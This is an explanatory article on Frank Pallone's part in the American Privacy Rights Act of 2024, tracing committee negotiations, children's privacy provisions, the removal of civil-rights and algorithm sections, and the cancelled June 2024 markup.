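# Frank Pallone and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

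## The bill, the committee and Pallone's earlier privacy law proposal

The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 (APRA) proposed a single national law on how companies in the United States collect, use and sell personal data. Two Washington State lawmakers, Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, drafted it, but it never became law. Frank Pallone of New Jersey was the most senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for the bill. He asked for a stronger text in April 2024, and in June he cosponsored a version that lacked the original sections on civil rights and algorithms. He blamed Republican leaders when the committee's vote on that version was cancelled. His public protest was about the cancellation, not the removal of those sections. Two years earlier, Pallone had led his own bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA),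 through the same committee, and much of APRA came from it.

### The committee and the path of a bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee covers subjects from Medicare to motor vehicle safety. Its *Jurisdiction* page lists privacy, data security and consumer protection among them, so a general privacy law starts in this committee. The chair, who comes from the House majority, decides which bills the committee takes up and when. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party. Pallone was chair and Rodgers was ranking member in 2021 and 2022, and they exchanged posts after Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. In 2024, Pallone could therefore propose amendments and help deliver Democratic votes, but Rodgers set the timetable.

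Large bills often begin as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before formally introducing the bill. A subcommittee hears witnesses and then holds a markup, where members debate, amend and vote on the text. The full committee then holds its own markup. APRA had its subcommittee hearing on 17 April 2024. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reported in *APRA Discussion Draft Advanced by House Subcommittee* (2024) that the subcommittee advanced the draft on 23 May. The next step was the full committee.

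Committee approval makes a bill eligible for a vote of the whole House, but the Speaker decides whether and when that vote happens. Goodwin's *Pelosi Opposes Proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act, Seeks New Preemption* (2022) made this point about ADPPA. A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate, where a separate Commerce Committee, with its own chair and ranking member, handles privacy.

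### Data minimization

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information about children under 13, but no general privacy law. Outside those areas, people depend mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The official report on Pallone's bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), describes the agency's limited powers. The FTC can act when a company causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It can also act when a company breaks its own promises about data, but no federal rule requires companies to make such promises.

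Much of the data economy relies on notice and consent. A company discloses what it does with data, the user agrees, and the company may then do what it disclosed. Data minimization instead starts from what data the company needs to provide the service the user asked for.

A flashlight app shows the difference. Under notice and consent, it may record and sell the phone's location if a policy mentions this somewhere and the user taps "agree". Under data minimization, that tap does not by itself make the collection lawful, and the app does not need the location to switch on a light. Pallone (2024), in *Opening Statement as prepared for delivery*, gave flashlight apps as an example of what the rule would stop. He argued that notice and consent puts an unreasonable burden on consumers and "simply does not work".

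Both bills made exceptions to the rule. ADPPA allowed seventeen purposes beyond the service requested, and APRA's first draft allowed fifteen, including market research and the defense of legal claims. As a second safeguard, both bills generally required a company to get a person's express consent before passing sensitive data, such as health information or precise location, to anyone else.

### Preemption and the right to sue

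Data minimization had support from both parties. But disagreement over who should write the rules and who should enforce them, which are questions more of power than of privacy, had blocked a national law for years.

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws. By mid-2022, five states, starting with California, had passed comprehensive privacy laws, with different duties and means of enforcement. Republicans and much of industry wanted to replace them with one national standard. The committee's report on ADPPA cited an estimate from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that state laws could impose out-of-state costs of more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion on small businesses. That figure depends on every state passing a comprehensive law, and only five had done so by mid-2022.

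Many Democrats worried about losing state protections stronger than the federal ones. The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* described this division in its coverage of ADPPA. These Democrats preferred a federal "floor", which states may exceed, to a "ceiling", which they may not. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) summarizes a letter in which California's attorney general and nine others made this case, arguing that states need the freedom to respond to rapid changes in technology.

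A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Without one, enforcement falls to the FTC and state attorneys general, whose offices The Record's *Sweeping bipartisan comprehensive data privacy bill to be introduced by congressional leaders* called overburdened. Cantwell thought a federal law with weak enforcement should not override state law. Republicans feared suits that would profit lawyers more than consumers. Communications Daily's *Cantwell: Schumer Won't Take Up House Privacy Bill* (2022) reported that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, compared the danger to patent trolls. He did not reject the right outright but wanted it limited and clearly defined. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business associations took a harder line, complaining in a letter to Rodgers and Pallone that APRA would create more than ten new grounds for private suits.

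Each party wanted one of these provisions and disliked the other, so they could bargain, with Republicans accepting lawsuits in exchange for Democrats accepting preemption. The earlier bills in the table below come from the two parties before that bargain.

| Proposal | Effect on state privacy laws | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act | Displaces only laws that protect people less | Yes |
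| House Republicans' Control Our Data Act (2021 draft) | Displaces them | No |
| ADPPA, as the committee approved it in July 2022 | Displaces them, with a long list of exceptions | Yes, after a two-year delay |
| APRA, draft of April 2024 | Displaces them, with a list of exceptions | Yes, as soon as the law takes effect |

### ADPPA in 2022

Pallone released the draft of ADPPA on 2 June 2022 with Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, then the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee. A House subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 23 June, according to the law firm Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). The full committee approved it 53 to 2 on 20 July. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the bill as the first comprehensive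 privacy bill to become available for a vote of either full chamber.

Section 207 of the bill, "Civil Rights and Algorithms", was an earlier version of the sections dropped from APRA in 2024. It barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate in access to goods or services based on traits such as race, sex or disability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) noted two exceptions, one for companies that test their own practices for unlawful discrimination and one for efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers. The section also required large data holders, broadly companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than five million people or devices, to assess their algorithms for potential harms, describe their steps to reduce those harms, and submit the assessment to the FTC.

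The committee justified the ban on discriminatory uses of personal data by citing a gap in existing law, since federal privacy statutes each cover one sector and contain no general ban on such uses. It also pointed to evidence that these uses had disadvantaged people of color, often in home lending. The July 2022 draft of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) would let individuals enforce the ban in court, but not the duty to assess algorithms.

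Pallone had to defend the compromise against members of his own party. At the July 2022 markup, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed letting states exceed the bill's protections, a change many Democrats wanted. Pallone opposed the amendment, arguing that it would undermine compromises already in the bill and risk losing Republican support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). Eshoo and another California Democrat, Nanette Barragán, cast the only two votes against the bill.

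Pallone made concessions, but they did not satisfy the bill's two main opponents. According to Hunton's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022), the committee authorized California's privacy agency to enforce the federal law and cut the delay before private suits from four years to two.

Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had declared her opposition before the House subcommittee voted. She said that the bill had "major enforcement holes" and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, would not bring it up. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Reach Landmark Agreement on Bipartisan, Bicameral Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2024), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that she objected to the four-year delay and wanted to stop companies from using arbitration clauses, which send customers' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of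 a court. ADPPA voided such clauses only for minors.

California objected to the bill's preemption of state law. In August the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote to House leaders to oppose the bill, and its *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) warned that the bill would significantly weaken Californians' existing protections. The agency's director, Ashkan Soltani, told the Los Angeles Times that a preemptive federal law would, for example, end Californians' right to opt out of automated profiling based on their data. On 1 September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, praised the committee's work but raised the state's concerns, as Orrick's *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill* (2022) reported. She promised to work with Pallone on a solution. A week earlier 48 public interest groups had urged her to move the bill, which they considered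 a meaningful compromise, but she never called a vote on it.

Accounts differ on who stopped ADPPA. Akin Gump attributes its failure to Cantwell, while Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* emphasizes the lobbying campaign by California officials, which won over Pelosi. The two explanations are compatible. Pelosi controlled the House floor, so her position was the direct reason the House did not vote. Cantwell's opposition made the Senate unlikely to take up anything the House passed, which probably left Pelosi little reason to override her own state. Pallone filed the committee's official report on 30 December 2022, days before the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

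### APRA and the "four corners"

Rodgers, now chair, made her next attempt with Senator Cantwell, who had opposed the last one. They released the discussion draft of APRA on 7 April 2024. Pallone was not an author. Duball wrote in *US House subcommittee kicks off draft American Privacy Rights Act consideration* that Rodgers and Cantwell were, by all indications, the draft's only architects, potentially sidelining Pallone and Ted Cruz of Texas, who had succeeded Wicker as ranking member of the Senate committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's announcement, *Committee Chairs Rodgers, Cantwell Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, quotes only the two chairs.

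The draft kept ADPPA's basic design: data minimization, rights to see, correct and delete one's data, a ban on discriminatory uses, and enforcement by the FTC, the states and individuals. The changes largely moved the bill toward Cantwell's position. People could sue as soon as the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and arbitration clauses would no longer bind anyone who had suffered a "substantial privacy harm". The draft also gave people a new right to opt out of algorithms that make consequential decisions about them on matters such as housing, employment and credit.

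APRA offered California less than ADPPA had. ADPPA would have preserved the state's law on private suits over data breaches, and a similar exception protected an Illinois law on biometric data. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) explains that APRA dropped these express exceptions and instead let people claim the remedies of those state laws in certain cases. California's regulator again asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. APRA also omitted several of ADPPA's protections for children, and when Pallone welcomed the draft, the first change he requested was to strengthen those protections.

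Congressional negotiators call the chairs and ranking members of the House and Senate commerce committees the "four corners". Their agreement matters because the chairs decide whether a bill gets a markup, while the ranking members can help bring the minority's votes, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In 2022, Schumer's office said he supported a privacy bill on which all four agreed. ADPPA had the support of every one of the four except Cantwell, while APRA began with the support of two. Cruz said within days that the draft as written had "no chance of passing", according to Communications Daily's *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move* (2024), and he particularly objected to the private right of action.

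That made Pallone the committee leader whose support Rodgers could still win. His support would restore the partnership behind the 53-2 vote and give House Democrats a reason to accept preemption a second time. She had it by 25 June 2024, when the formal bill, the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), listed him as a cosponsor. But a Republican Speaker now controlled the House floor, and Rodgers and Pallone did not.

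## The changes Pallone asked for in April and May 2024

Pallone supported APRA's basic design from the start but wanted a stronger text. At the April hearing he asked for four protections, all from ADPPA, and asked that the provisions on artificial intelligence be reconsidered. The May draft included three of the four protections. On 23 May he welcomed that progress but said the bill still needed work, particularly on children's privacy. The subcommittee then approved the bill unanimously.

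### The April hearing

The subcommittee heard six witnesses on APRA and nine other bills, several of them about children online, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group's summary, *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans’ Data Privacy Rights* (2024). In his opening statement, Pallone praised the draft for relying on data minimization. He expected the rule to restrict flashlight apps, and also to stop dating apps from gathering health information for targeted marketing and wellness apps from selling mental health information to data brokers.

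He then described what the draft lacked. A later IAPP news report, *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*, described him as "openly down on aspects of the bill", a surprise after his partnership with Rodgers on ADPPA. His prepared text was more positive than that suggests. He said he was pleased that the draft adopted so much of ADPPA, optimistic about passing a law, and committed to working with Rodgers to do so.

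### Protections for children

Most of Pallone's requests concerned children. The April draft classed all information about people under 17 as sensitive, so the bill's consent rule for sharing sensitive data applied to it. The draft also let companies use some data for advertising, but not sensitive data, as Bernard (2024) notes in *How Does the American Privacy Rights Act Protect Children?* The drafters may have left ADPPA's more specific protections for minors to later negotiation, as Zweifel-Keegan inferred in *A view from DC* from how they had removed those protections.

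Pallone first asked for an explicit ban on targeted advertising to children, who he said often cannot tell advertising from other content. ADPPA would have banned it for people under 17, but only when a company knew the person's age. According to the Congressional Research Service, ADPPA would have treated certain social media companies and large data holders as knowing a person's age in more circumstances. An explicit ban in APRA would protect children regardless of how a court read the rules on sensitive data or whether their families opted out of targeted advertising.

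He also wanted companies to practice "privacy by design", which means considering privacy while developing a product. They would have to adopt policies for finding and reducing risks to children. For example, the maker of a children's game would need to consider the risks of sharing players' locations before releasing the game. ADPPA included such a duty, but the April draft had no section on it.

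Finally, Pallone suggested a Youth Privacy Division at the FTC, to ensure that the agency put substantial resources into children's privacy. ADPPA would have created one. The April draft would have given the FTC a new bureau, comparable in size to its consumer protection and competition bureaus, but no youth division. Such a division would affect how much attention the FTC gave to children's cases, but would not give children any new rights.

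### The case against COPPA 2.0

Another bill at the hearing, COPPA 2.0, would have updated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The 1998 law requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. It covers services directed to children and services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. COPPA 2.0, which Republican Tim Walberg and Democrat Kathy Castor had just introduced in the House, would have extended the law to teenagers under 17, who could give their own consent. It would also have banned advertising aimed at individual minors and covered services whose operators could reasonably be expected to know a user's age.

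Pallone argued that COPPA 2.0 would give minors less protection than APRA gave adults. Under COPPA 2.0, he said, once a teenager or a child's parent consented, a company would be largely free to collect, use and disclose the minor's data. Under APRA, data minimization would still apply even after an adult consented.

Pallone raised this point with the witnesses. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered that COPPA 2.0's minimization rules covered only the collection of data, while APRA's also covered its later use and transfer. Jain thought APRA's standard for collection was stricter too, Tiber Creek Group reported. Pallone also asked whether a general law would protect children better than one written only for them. Jain favored a law for both adults and children, partly so that children would not end up with less protection, according to the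 think tank R Street's *Strong Bipartisan Commitment to Pass Comprehensive Federal Privacy and Security Legislation Continues*.

Pallone's argument is strongest on what companies may do with data after collecting it. It is weaker on advertising, where COPPA 2.0 contained a ban and the April draft of APRA did not. Because APRA covered minors as well as adults, passing both bills would have given children the protections of both. His comparison was a good reason not to pass COPPA 2.0 instead of a general privacy law, but a weaker reason not to pass it alongside one.

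### Deleting data that brokers already hold

Data brokers make most of their money from information about people they don't deal with directly. The April draft would have required the FTC to set up a central registry of brokers with a "Do Not Collect" option. A person could use it to tell every registered broker, in one request, to stop collecting their data.

That request would not affect data the brokers already had, which could include years of a person's addresses and purchases in hundreds of databases, and the brokers could go on selling it. The draft gave people a right to have their data deleted, but they would have to ask each company separately. Pallone pointed out that ADPPA had gone further by including a single mechanism for telling all brokers to delete a person's information, and he asked the committee to explore additional tools of this kind.

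A broker that deletes someone's information on request could later buy it again, so people would need both options, one to clear existing records and the other to prevent new ones.

### Civil rights and artificial intelligence

Pallone's last point was that "privacy rights are civil rights" in a digital society. He warned that AI, combined with personal data, can be "weaponized" to deny people an equal chance of finding a home or a job, or of hearing about products and services.

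Another witness, David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, said that companies increasingly use algorithms without adequate testing, and that this often shuts some groups out of opportunities or makes them pay higher prices. He also said that companies had kept certain ads from minority communities, which matters because people learn of opportunities through advertising.

The draft included provisions on discrimination and algorithms. Pallone asked the committee to examine whether they adequately reflected what it had learned about AI since it approved ADPPA two years earlier. He singled out generative AI, which produces text and images. ChatGPT, which introduced many people to the technology, had appeared four months after the ADPPA vote.

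Pallone did not propose specific wording for these provisions. His statement shows that he considered them important in April, but he made it two months before they were removed from the bill, so it cannot be an objection to that.

### The May draft

The committee released a new draft about 36 hours before the subcommittee's markup on 23 May. The table compares that draft with Pallone's four specific requests.

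| Pallone's request | ADPPA | APRA, April draft | APRA, May draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeted advertising to children | Yes, if the company knew the person was under 17 | No explicit ban | Yes, for people under 17 |
| Privacy by design, with attention to children | Yes | No | Yes |
| Youth privacy division at the FTC | Yes | No | No |
| Single request to delete data held by all brokers | Yes | No | Yes |

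The new advertising ban was one sentence long, and its reach depended on how the bill defined targeted advertising. The 21 May draft defined it mainly as advertising based on a person's activity over time, either across unrelated websites or on a very large social media platform. An ad based on what a child did inside one smaller app would generally fall outside that definition, although the rules on sensitive data might still have prevented it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the ban also did not address cases in which a company did not know a user's age.

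The section on privacy by design closely followed Pallone's request. Companies would have to "identify, assess, and mitigate" privacy risks to minors, considering the needs of different age groups where relevant. Their policies could also reflect the cost of these measures relative to the risks.

For data brokers, the draft added a "Delete My Data" option next to "Do Not Collect". Brokers would have 30 days to comply, but could keep data they had collected directly from the person. People would have to send the request themselves, not through a third party. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, another Democrat behind this change, said at the markup that she had suggested it, according to Perrino (2024), in *Push for Independent Research in Tech Accountability Legislation*.

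The provisions on discrimination and algorithms stayed in the bill, but with a new exception. A company could refuse to let someone opt out of an algorithmic decision if offering the choice would be prohibitively expensive or technically impracticable.

The draft also gained a second part, called COPPA 2.0, which left out much of the bill of that name. It did not extend COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, to teenagers. Zweifel-Keegan reported that it also removed the rule applying COPPA to services that actually knew they were collecting a child's data, leaving only services directed to children. A general social media platform that knew a user was ten would no longer have duties under COPPA. Three children's advocacy groups warned that this could weaken existing protections.

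The Public Interest Privacy Center, another advocacy group, took a more favorable view. It wanted more protections for teenagers, but said APRA's general rules effectively retained almost everything missing from the Senate's version of COPPA 2.0. This was close to Pallone's argument in April. APRA's rules would still cover that ten-year-old's data, but the platform would no longer need a parent's consent under COPPA to collect it.

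### The subcommittee markup on 23 May

At the markup, Pallone (2024), in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of Three Bills*, credited Rodgers with adding language that sought to address several of his and other Democrats' highest priorities, but said there was "still more work to do" before the full committee's markup. Rodgers (2024), in *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*, called him a trusted partner who had "worked to improve this current draft". This suggests that his influence on the bill had grown, since he had apparently had no part in writing the April version.

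Pallone spoke again when the subcommittee took up APRA. IAPP reported that he acknowledged the new draft eased some of his concerns, but that he raised three problems after only a limited review. He said the draft still did not fully address children's privacy, defined targeted advertising too loosely, and should preserve the privacy powers of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). "Great progress has been made at this point, but we're not there yet," he said. IAPP's account does not mention any remaining complaint about civil rights or AI.

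The FCC regulates telephone and other communications companies and has its own privacy rules for them. APRA would have displaced most of those rules for data that the bill covered, with exceptions such as the FCC's rule on data breaches. The April draft would also have displaced most of them, but Pallone had not mentioned the issue in his statement at the hearing. David Morar of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy research group, agreed with Pallone. He warned that the change could make it hard to hold telecom companies accountable, and said that ADPPA had placed much narrower limits on the FCC's authority. But former FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen had argued at the April hearing that a single agency should be in charge.

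Other members also objected. Castor called the draft weak on children's privacy, and Walberg complained that its version of COPPA 2.0 lacked the substance of their bill. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, said she could not support the draft in the full committee without changes to provisions that might limit state attorneys general. Rodgers promised to keep working on the children's provisions.

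The subcommittee adopted no amendments and approved the draft by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Advance Data Privacy Bill That Brings Mixed Reviews* (2024) described the approval as unanimous. Many members supported the draft to keep the bill moving, expecting to settle their objections before the full committee's markup.

Members did not complain that day about preemption or private lawsuits, the two issues that had long divided the parties. But both issues still troubled the Republicans who controlled the House floor. Axios reported that Speaker Mike Johnson and his two top deputies wanted major changes before they would support the bill.

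## June 2024: the deleted sections, Pallone's cosponsorship and the cancelled markup

On 20 June the committee's leaders released a third draft of APRA, without the sections on civil rights and algorithms. Pallone had said at the April hearing that privacy rights are civil rights, but on 25 June he cosponsored the bill without those sections. The full committee was due to mark up the bill two days later.

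### What the deleted sections required

The two sections filled 13 of the May draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Landmark AI provisions dropped from House privacy bill headed to markup* that the section on civil rights and algorithms would have been an unprecedented step in US AI policy.

That section began by barring companies from collecting, using or sharing personal data in ways that denied people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The draft kept ADPPA's exceptions for self-testing and for widening a pool of applicants or customers, and added one for choosing participants in market research. If the FTC learned of a possible violation, it had to pass the information to any federal agency with power to act on it.

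In the May draft, the section covered algorithms that use personal data to make consequential decisions or substantially assist people making them. The draft defined these as decisions about housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance and access to public places such as hotels. It required large data holders to assess such an algorithm when they began using it and every year afterwards. They had to describe its purpose, data and results, its potential to harm people because of their race, sex or other protected traits, and their efforts to reduce that harm. Developers had to evaluate an algorithm's design before releasing it. Companies had up to two years after enactment to begin.

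The May text let companies conduct these assessments themselves, although The Record described them as assessments by independent third parties. A company that assessed itself had to send the result to the Commerce Department. A company that hired an outside auditor only had to certify that the assessment was complete and keep the report for five years. Congress could ask to see any assessment, but the public had no right to see them.

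The April draft required assessments from large companies whose algorithms posed a "consequential risk of harm" in certain areas, including uses involving minors and advertising for healthcare or credit, according to *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* on the law blog Inside Privacy. An algorithm that only chose which credit ads people saw could have needed an assessment under the April draft but not under the May one.

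The other deleted section would have let people opt out of automated decisions and have a human decide instead. A company would have had to tell them that it was using an algorithm and explain how the algorithm worked and what outcomes were possible. If it refused an opt-out because of cost or technical limits, it would have had to explain why in detail.

### A landlord who screens tenants by algorithm

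Suppose a national property company uses software to score rental applicants and rejects anyone below a certain score. The table shows what APRA would have required of the company before and after the deletion.

| Question | May draft | H.R. 8818 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bill itself ban using applicants' data in a discriminatory way? | Yes | No |
| Must the landlord tell applicants about the algorithm and how it works? | Yes | No specific duty |
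| Can an applicant ask for a human decision? | Yes, unless this is impracticable or too costly | No |
| Must the landlord assess the algorithm for potential harm? | Yes, every year, if it is a large data holder | No |
| Must the software's developer evaluate the design before release? | Yes | No |

Housing discrimination would have remained illegal under H.R. 8818, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans it. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before complaining about it, and the deleted sections would have given applicants and regulators more information about how the software worked.

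The applicant would have kept APRA's general rights, including the right to see and correct personal data. Correcting data would help if the score rested on a wrong income figure, but not if a biased formula had produced the score from accurate data.

Both the May and June drafts exempted small businesses, so a landlord with one building would probably have owed applicants none of these duties. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), which represents low-income consumers, complained that APRA also exempted credit bureaus, whose reports landlords often use to screen tenants. Because the June draft removed the civil-rights protections as well, the center called it "worse than no bill".

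### Pallone's agreement to the new text

Rodgers introduced H.R. 8818 on 25 June. The U.S. Congress text lists three cosponsors: Pallone, the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis and the Illinois Democrat Jan Schakowsky. Bilirakis and Schakowsky led their parties on the subcommittee that had approved the May draft. The bill's table of contents omits both deleted sections, and its definitions no longer include "consequential decision" or "covered algorithm".

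IAPP reported that Rodgers and Pallone had agreed to the new text, and that Pallone had reservations before signing off on it. His support gave the bill three of the "four corners", provided that Cantwell still backed the House version.

None of this shows who proposed the deletion. The advocacy group Free Press wrote in *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards* (2024) that Rodgers and Pallone had struck the language. As sponsor and cosponsor, they shared responsibility for the text, whoever suggested the cut. The Record asked spokespersons for both to comment and received no reply.

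Joe Jones, IAPP's research director, told The Record that the deletion was probably the result of "horse trading" in Congress, but he did not say who had traded what. He noted that Pallone appeared to support the new version after not clearly backing the earlier ones. Zweifel-Keegan thought it was too early to be certain. He pointed out that Politico had reported serious opposition to the previous draft among House Republican leaders at almost the same moment the new one appeared. He also suggested that the committee might have removed the sections to fix them and restore them later.

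The deletion was most likely an attempt to win over Republicans, since IAPP judged that the new text arguably favored their positions. Pallone did not publicly explain at the time why he accepted it. He may have considered it a worthwhile concession for a national privacy law, or expected to restore the sections later.

### What Pallone gained

The June draft revised the text on all three subjects Pallone had raised on 23 May: children's privacy, targeted advertising and the FCC's powers.

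Under a new standard, a company would count as knowing that a user was a child or teenager if the circumstances fairly implied it, and the FTC would write rules clarifying the standard. The maker of a video app full of cartoons and school jokes, for example, would find it harder to claim that it didn't know children were using it.

The definition of targeted advertising now clearly covered ads that follow people from one site to another, and nearly all ads on the largest social media platforms. The new draft also limited ads based on what a child did within a single app, which the May ban had generally not covered. These ads had to suit the child's age and could use no personal data except the fact that the user was a minor. Parents would give consent for children under 13, while teenagers could give their own.

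The U.S. Congress draft of 20 June kept Pallone's main gain on data brokers, the single deletion request added in May, but slightly narrowed the definition of a broker. Under one of the two tests in the May draft, a company qualified if it made money from processing or transferring data about more than five million people that it had not collected directly from them. The June draft changed "or" to "and", so a company that only analyzed such data would no longer meet that test.

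Zweifel-Keegan reported that the draft also reworked the bill's relationship to telecommunications law, without saying whether this preserved more of the FCC's authority.

These revisions could have been traded for the deletion, since both appeared in the same draft. But that draft contained dozens of changes, some of which helped business. People seeking compensation would generally have to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, up from 30, except for some claims of substantial privacy harm. The draft also exempted data on a person's own device. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called this a "massive loophole" that would grow as phones and computers became able to run more AI themselves.

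The new rules for children also addressed a different problem from the deleted sections. They would limit how companies advertise to children, which would not help an adult refused an apartment because of discrimination. The deleted sections would have protected people of any age from such decisions.

### Reactions to the June draft

Civil-rights groups condemned the deletion. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which a coalition sent to Rodgers and Pallone on 25 June, asked them to postpone the markup and restore the protections. Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024) reported that 56 groups signed the letter, led by the Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and the American Civil Liberties Union. The groups said they would oppose the bill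 if the committee did not restore the sections.

They argued mainly that a privacy law should stop companies from using personal data against people, as well as limit how much they collect. Data minimization would not necessarily prevent a company with a legitimate reason to hold someone's data from using it to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights remarked in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* that people denied an opportunity would take little comfort from learning that the denial had happened privately.

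The Lawyers' Committee added that the protections had bipartisan origins. ADPPA had included them, and Rodgers's earlier proposal, the Control Our Data Act, had contained provisions against discrimination. The ban therefore looks less like a purely Democratic demand, although Republicans could support it and still object to the rules on algorithms.

Critics of those rules thought they would push companies towards quotas. They worried that a company required to look for harm to particular groups might adjust its results until every group did equally well, even where the differences had causes other than bias. *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy written after the May draft appeared, argued that the original APRA would have imposed race and gender quotas on AI algorithms. The post said that publicity about this problem had already forced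 the drafters to drop much of the language in May, but that they had not gone far enough.

The May text required companies to describe how they would reduce harm to groups but set no quotas or numerical targets. The requirement could have created some pressure towards equal results, and the strength of that pressure would have depended largely on later guidance and rules from the Commerce Department.

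Jones defended the deletion on more practical grounds. He said legislators can delay or derail a bill by adding too much to it, and that he expected the algorithm rules to return in other legislation.

Democrats on the committee reacted differently. Schakowsky cosponsored the new bill with Pallone. Kathy Castor, who had called the May draft weak on children's privacy, told Communications Daily (2024) that the "politics" of removing the civil-rights section could cause trouble for COPPA 2.0 if that bill stayed attached to APRA. She preferred to pass the children's bills separately.

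The deletion did not satisfy business groups either. A lobby group for national advertisers and advertising agencies stated its "strong opposition" to the 20 June draft in a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder*. Communications Daily reported that Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, and three technology trade associations now all opposed APRA.

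### The night of 26 June and the cancellation

Rodgers met the committee's Republicans on 25 June to ease their concerns. Bob Latta of Ohio and Buddy Carter of Georgia were open about their doubts, IAPP reported, and Carter said many of his colleagues remained wary of the private right of action. Carter hoped to get the bill out of committee but wanted a commitment that the whole House would vote on it.

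On 26 June, committee Republicans told Communications Daily that Speaker Mike Johnson would not take up the bill as drafted. The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise said members had raised concerns "for months", and that he singled out the right to sue.

That evening Johnson and Scalise held a call with the committee's Republicans and left Rodgers out, IAPP reported, citing Punchbowl News. Scalise explained his objections and described his attempts to intervene in the drafting, which Rodgers had not allowed.

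Discussions continued into the next morning. The markup was due to begin at 10 a.m. on 27 June, with ten other bills on the agenda, including the Kids Online Safety Act. The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reported that Rodgers issued a statement four minutes before the scheduled start, promising to keep pursuing privacy rights. At about the same time, while members were still arriving, a Republican aide announced the cancellation in the hearing room. Anna Eshoo, who had voted against ADPPA in 2022, and the Idaho Republican Russ Fulcher heard the news along with the public.

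Pallone responded the same day. He called it "outrageous" that Republican leaders would "interfere with the Committee's bipartisan regular order process", meaning the usual committee procedure. He praised Rodgers's dedication and promised to keep working with her. "If this was easy somebody else would have done it already," he added, according to CyberScoop's *House panel abruptly cancels federal privacy bill vote*. He did not mention the deleted sections in the passages that CyberScoop, The Hill and IAPP published.

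Other Democrats also blamed the leadership. Schakowsky accused it of doing the bidding of "Big Tech and special interests", while Castor said that Johnson and Scalise had stepped in at the "11th hour" and undermined years of work, according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Cancels Privacy Markup Amid GOP Tension* (2024). Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, disagreed. In his view, the leaders had only made clear that they would not bring the bill to the floor in its current form, which he would not call interference.

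Johnson and Scalise went further than refusing a floor vote when they held a call with Rodgers' committee members without her. Pallone's complaint about interference fits that conduct better than Walberg's description does. Walberg did have a point, since deciding what reaches the floor is part of the leaders' job. An unnamed Republican lawmaker also told Axios (*What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act*, 2024) that Johnson and Scalise had spoken to Rodgers several times before the markup, so their opposition was no surprise.

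### Why Rodgers cancelled the markup

The evidence points most strongly to opposition from Republican leaders. Rodgers told Axios that she began the week believing she had the votes to get the bill through committee. She then received "a lot of input from leadership" to allow more time, and the leaders still did not support the bill on the morning of the markup. She said the committee "needed to regroup", and blamed confusion and misrepresentation of what the bill did. Her account largely agrees with Pallone's, since she also said this was "not how the House is supposed to operate".

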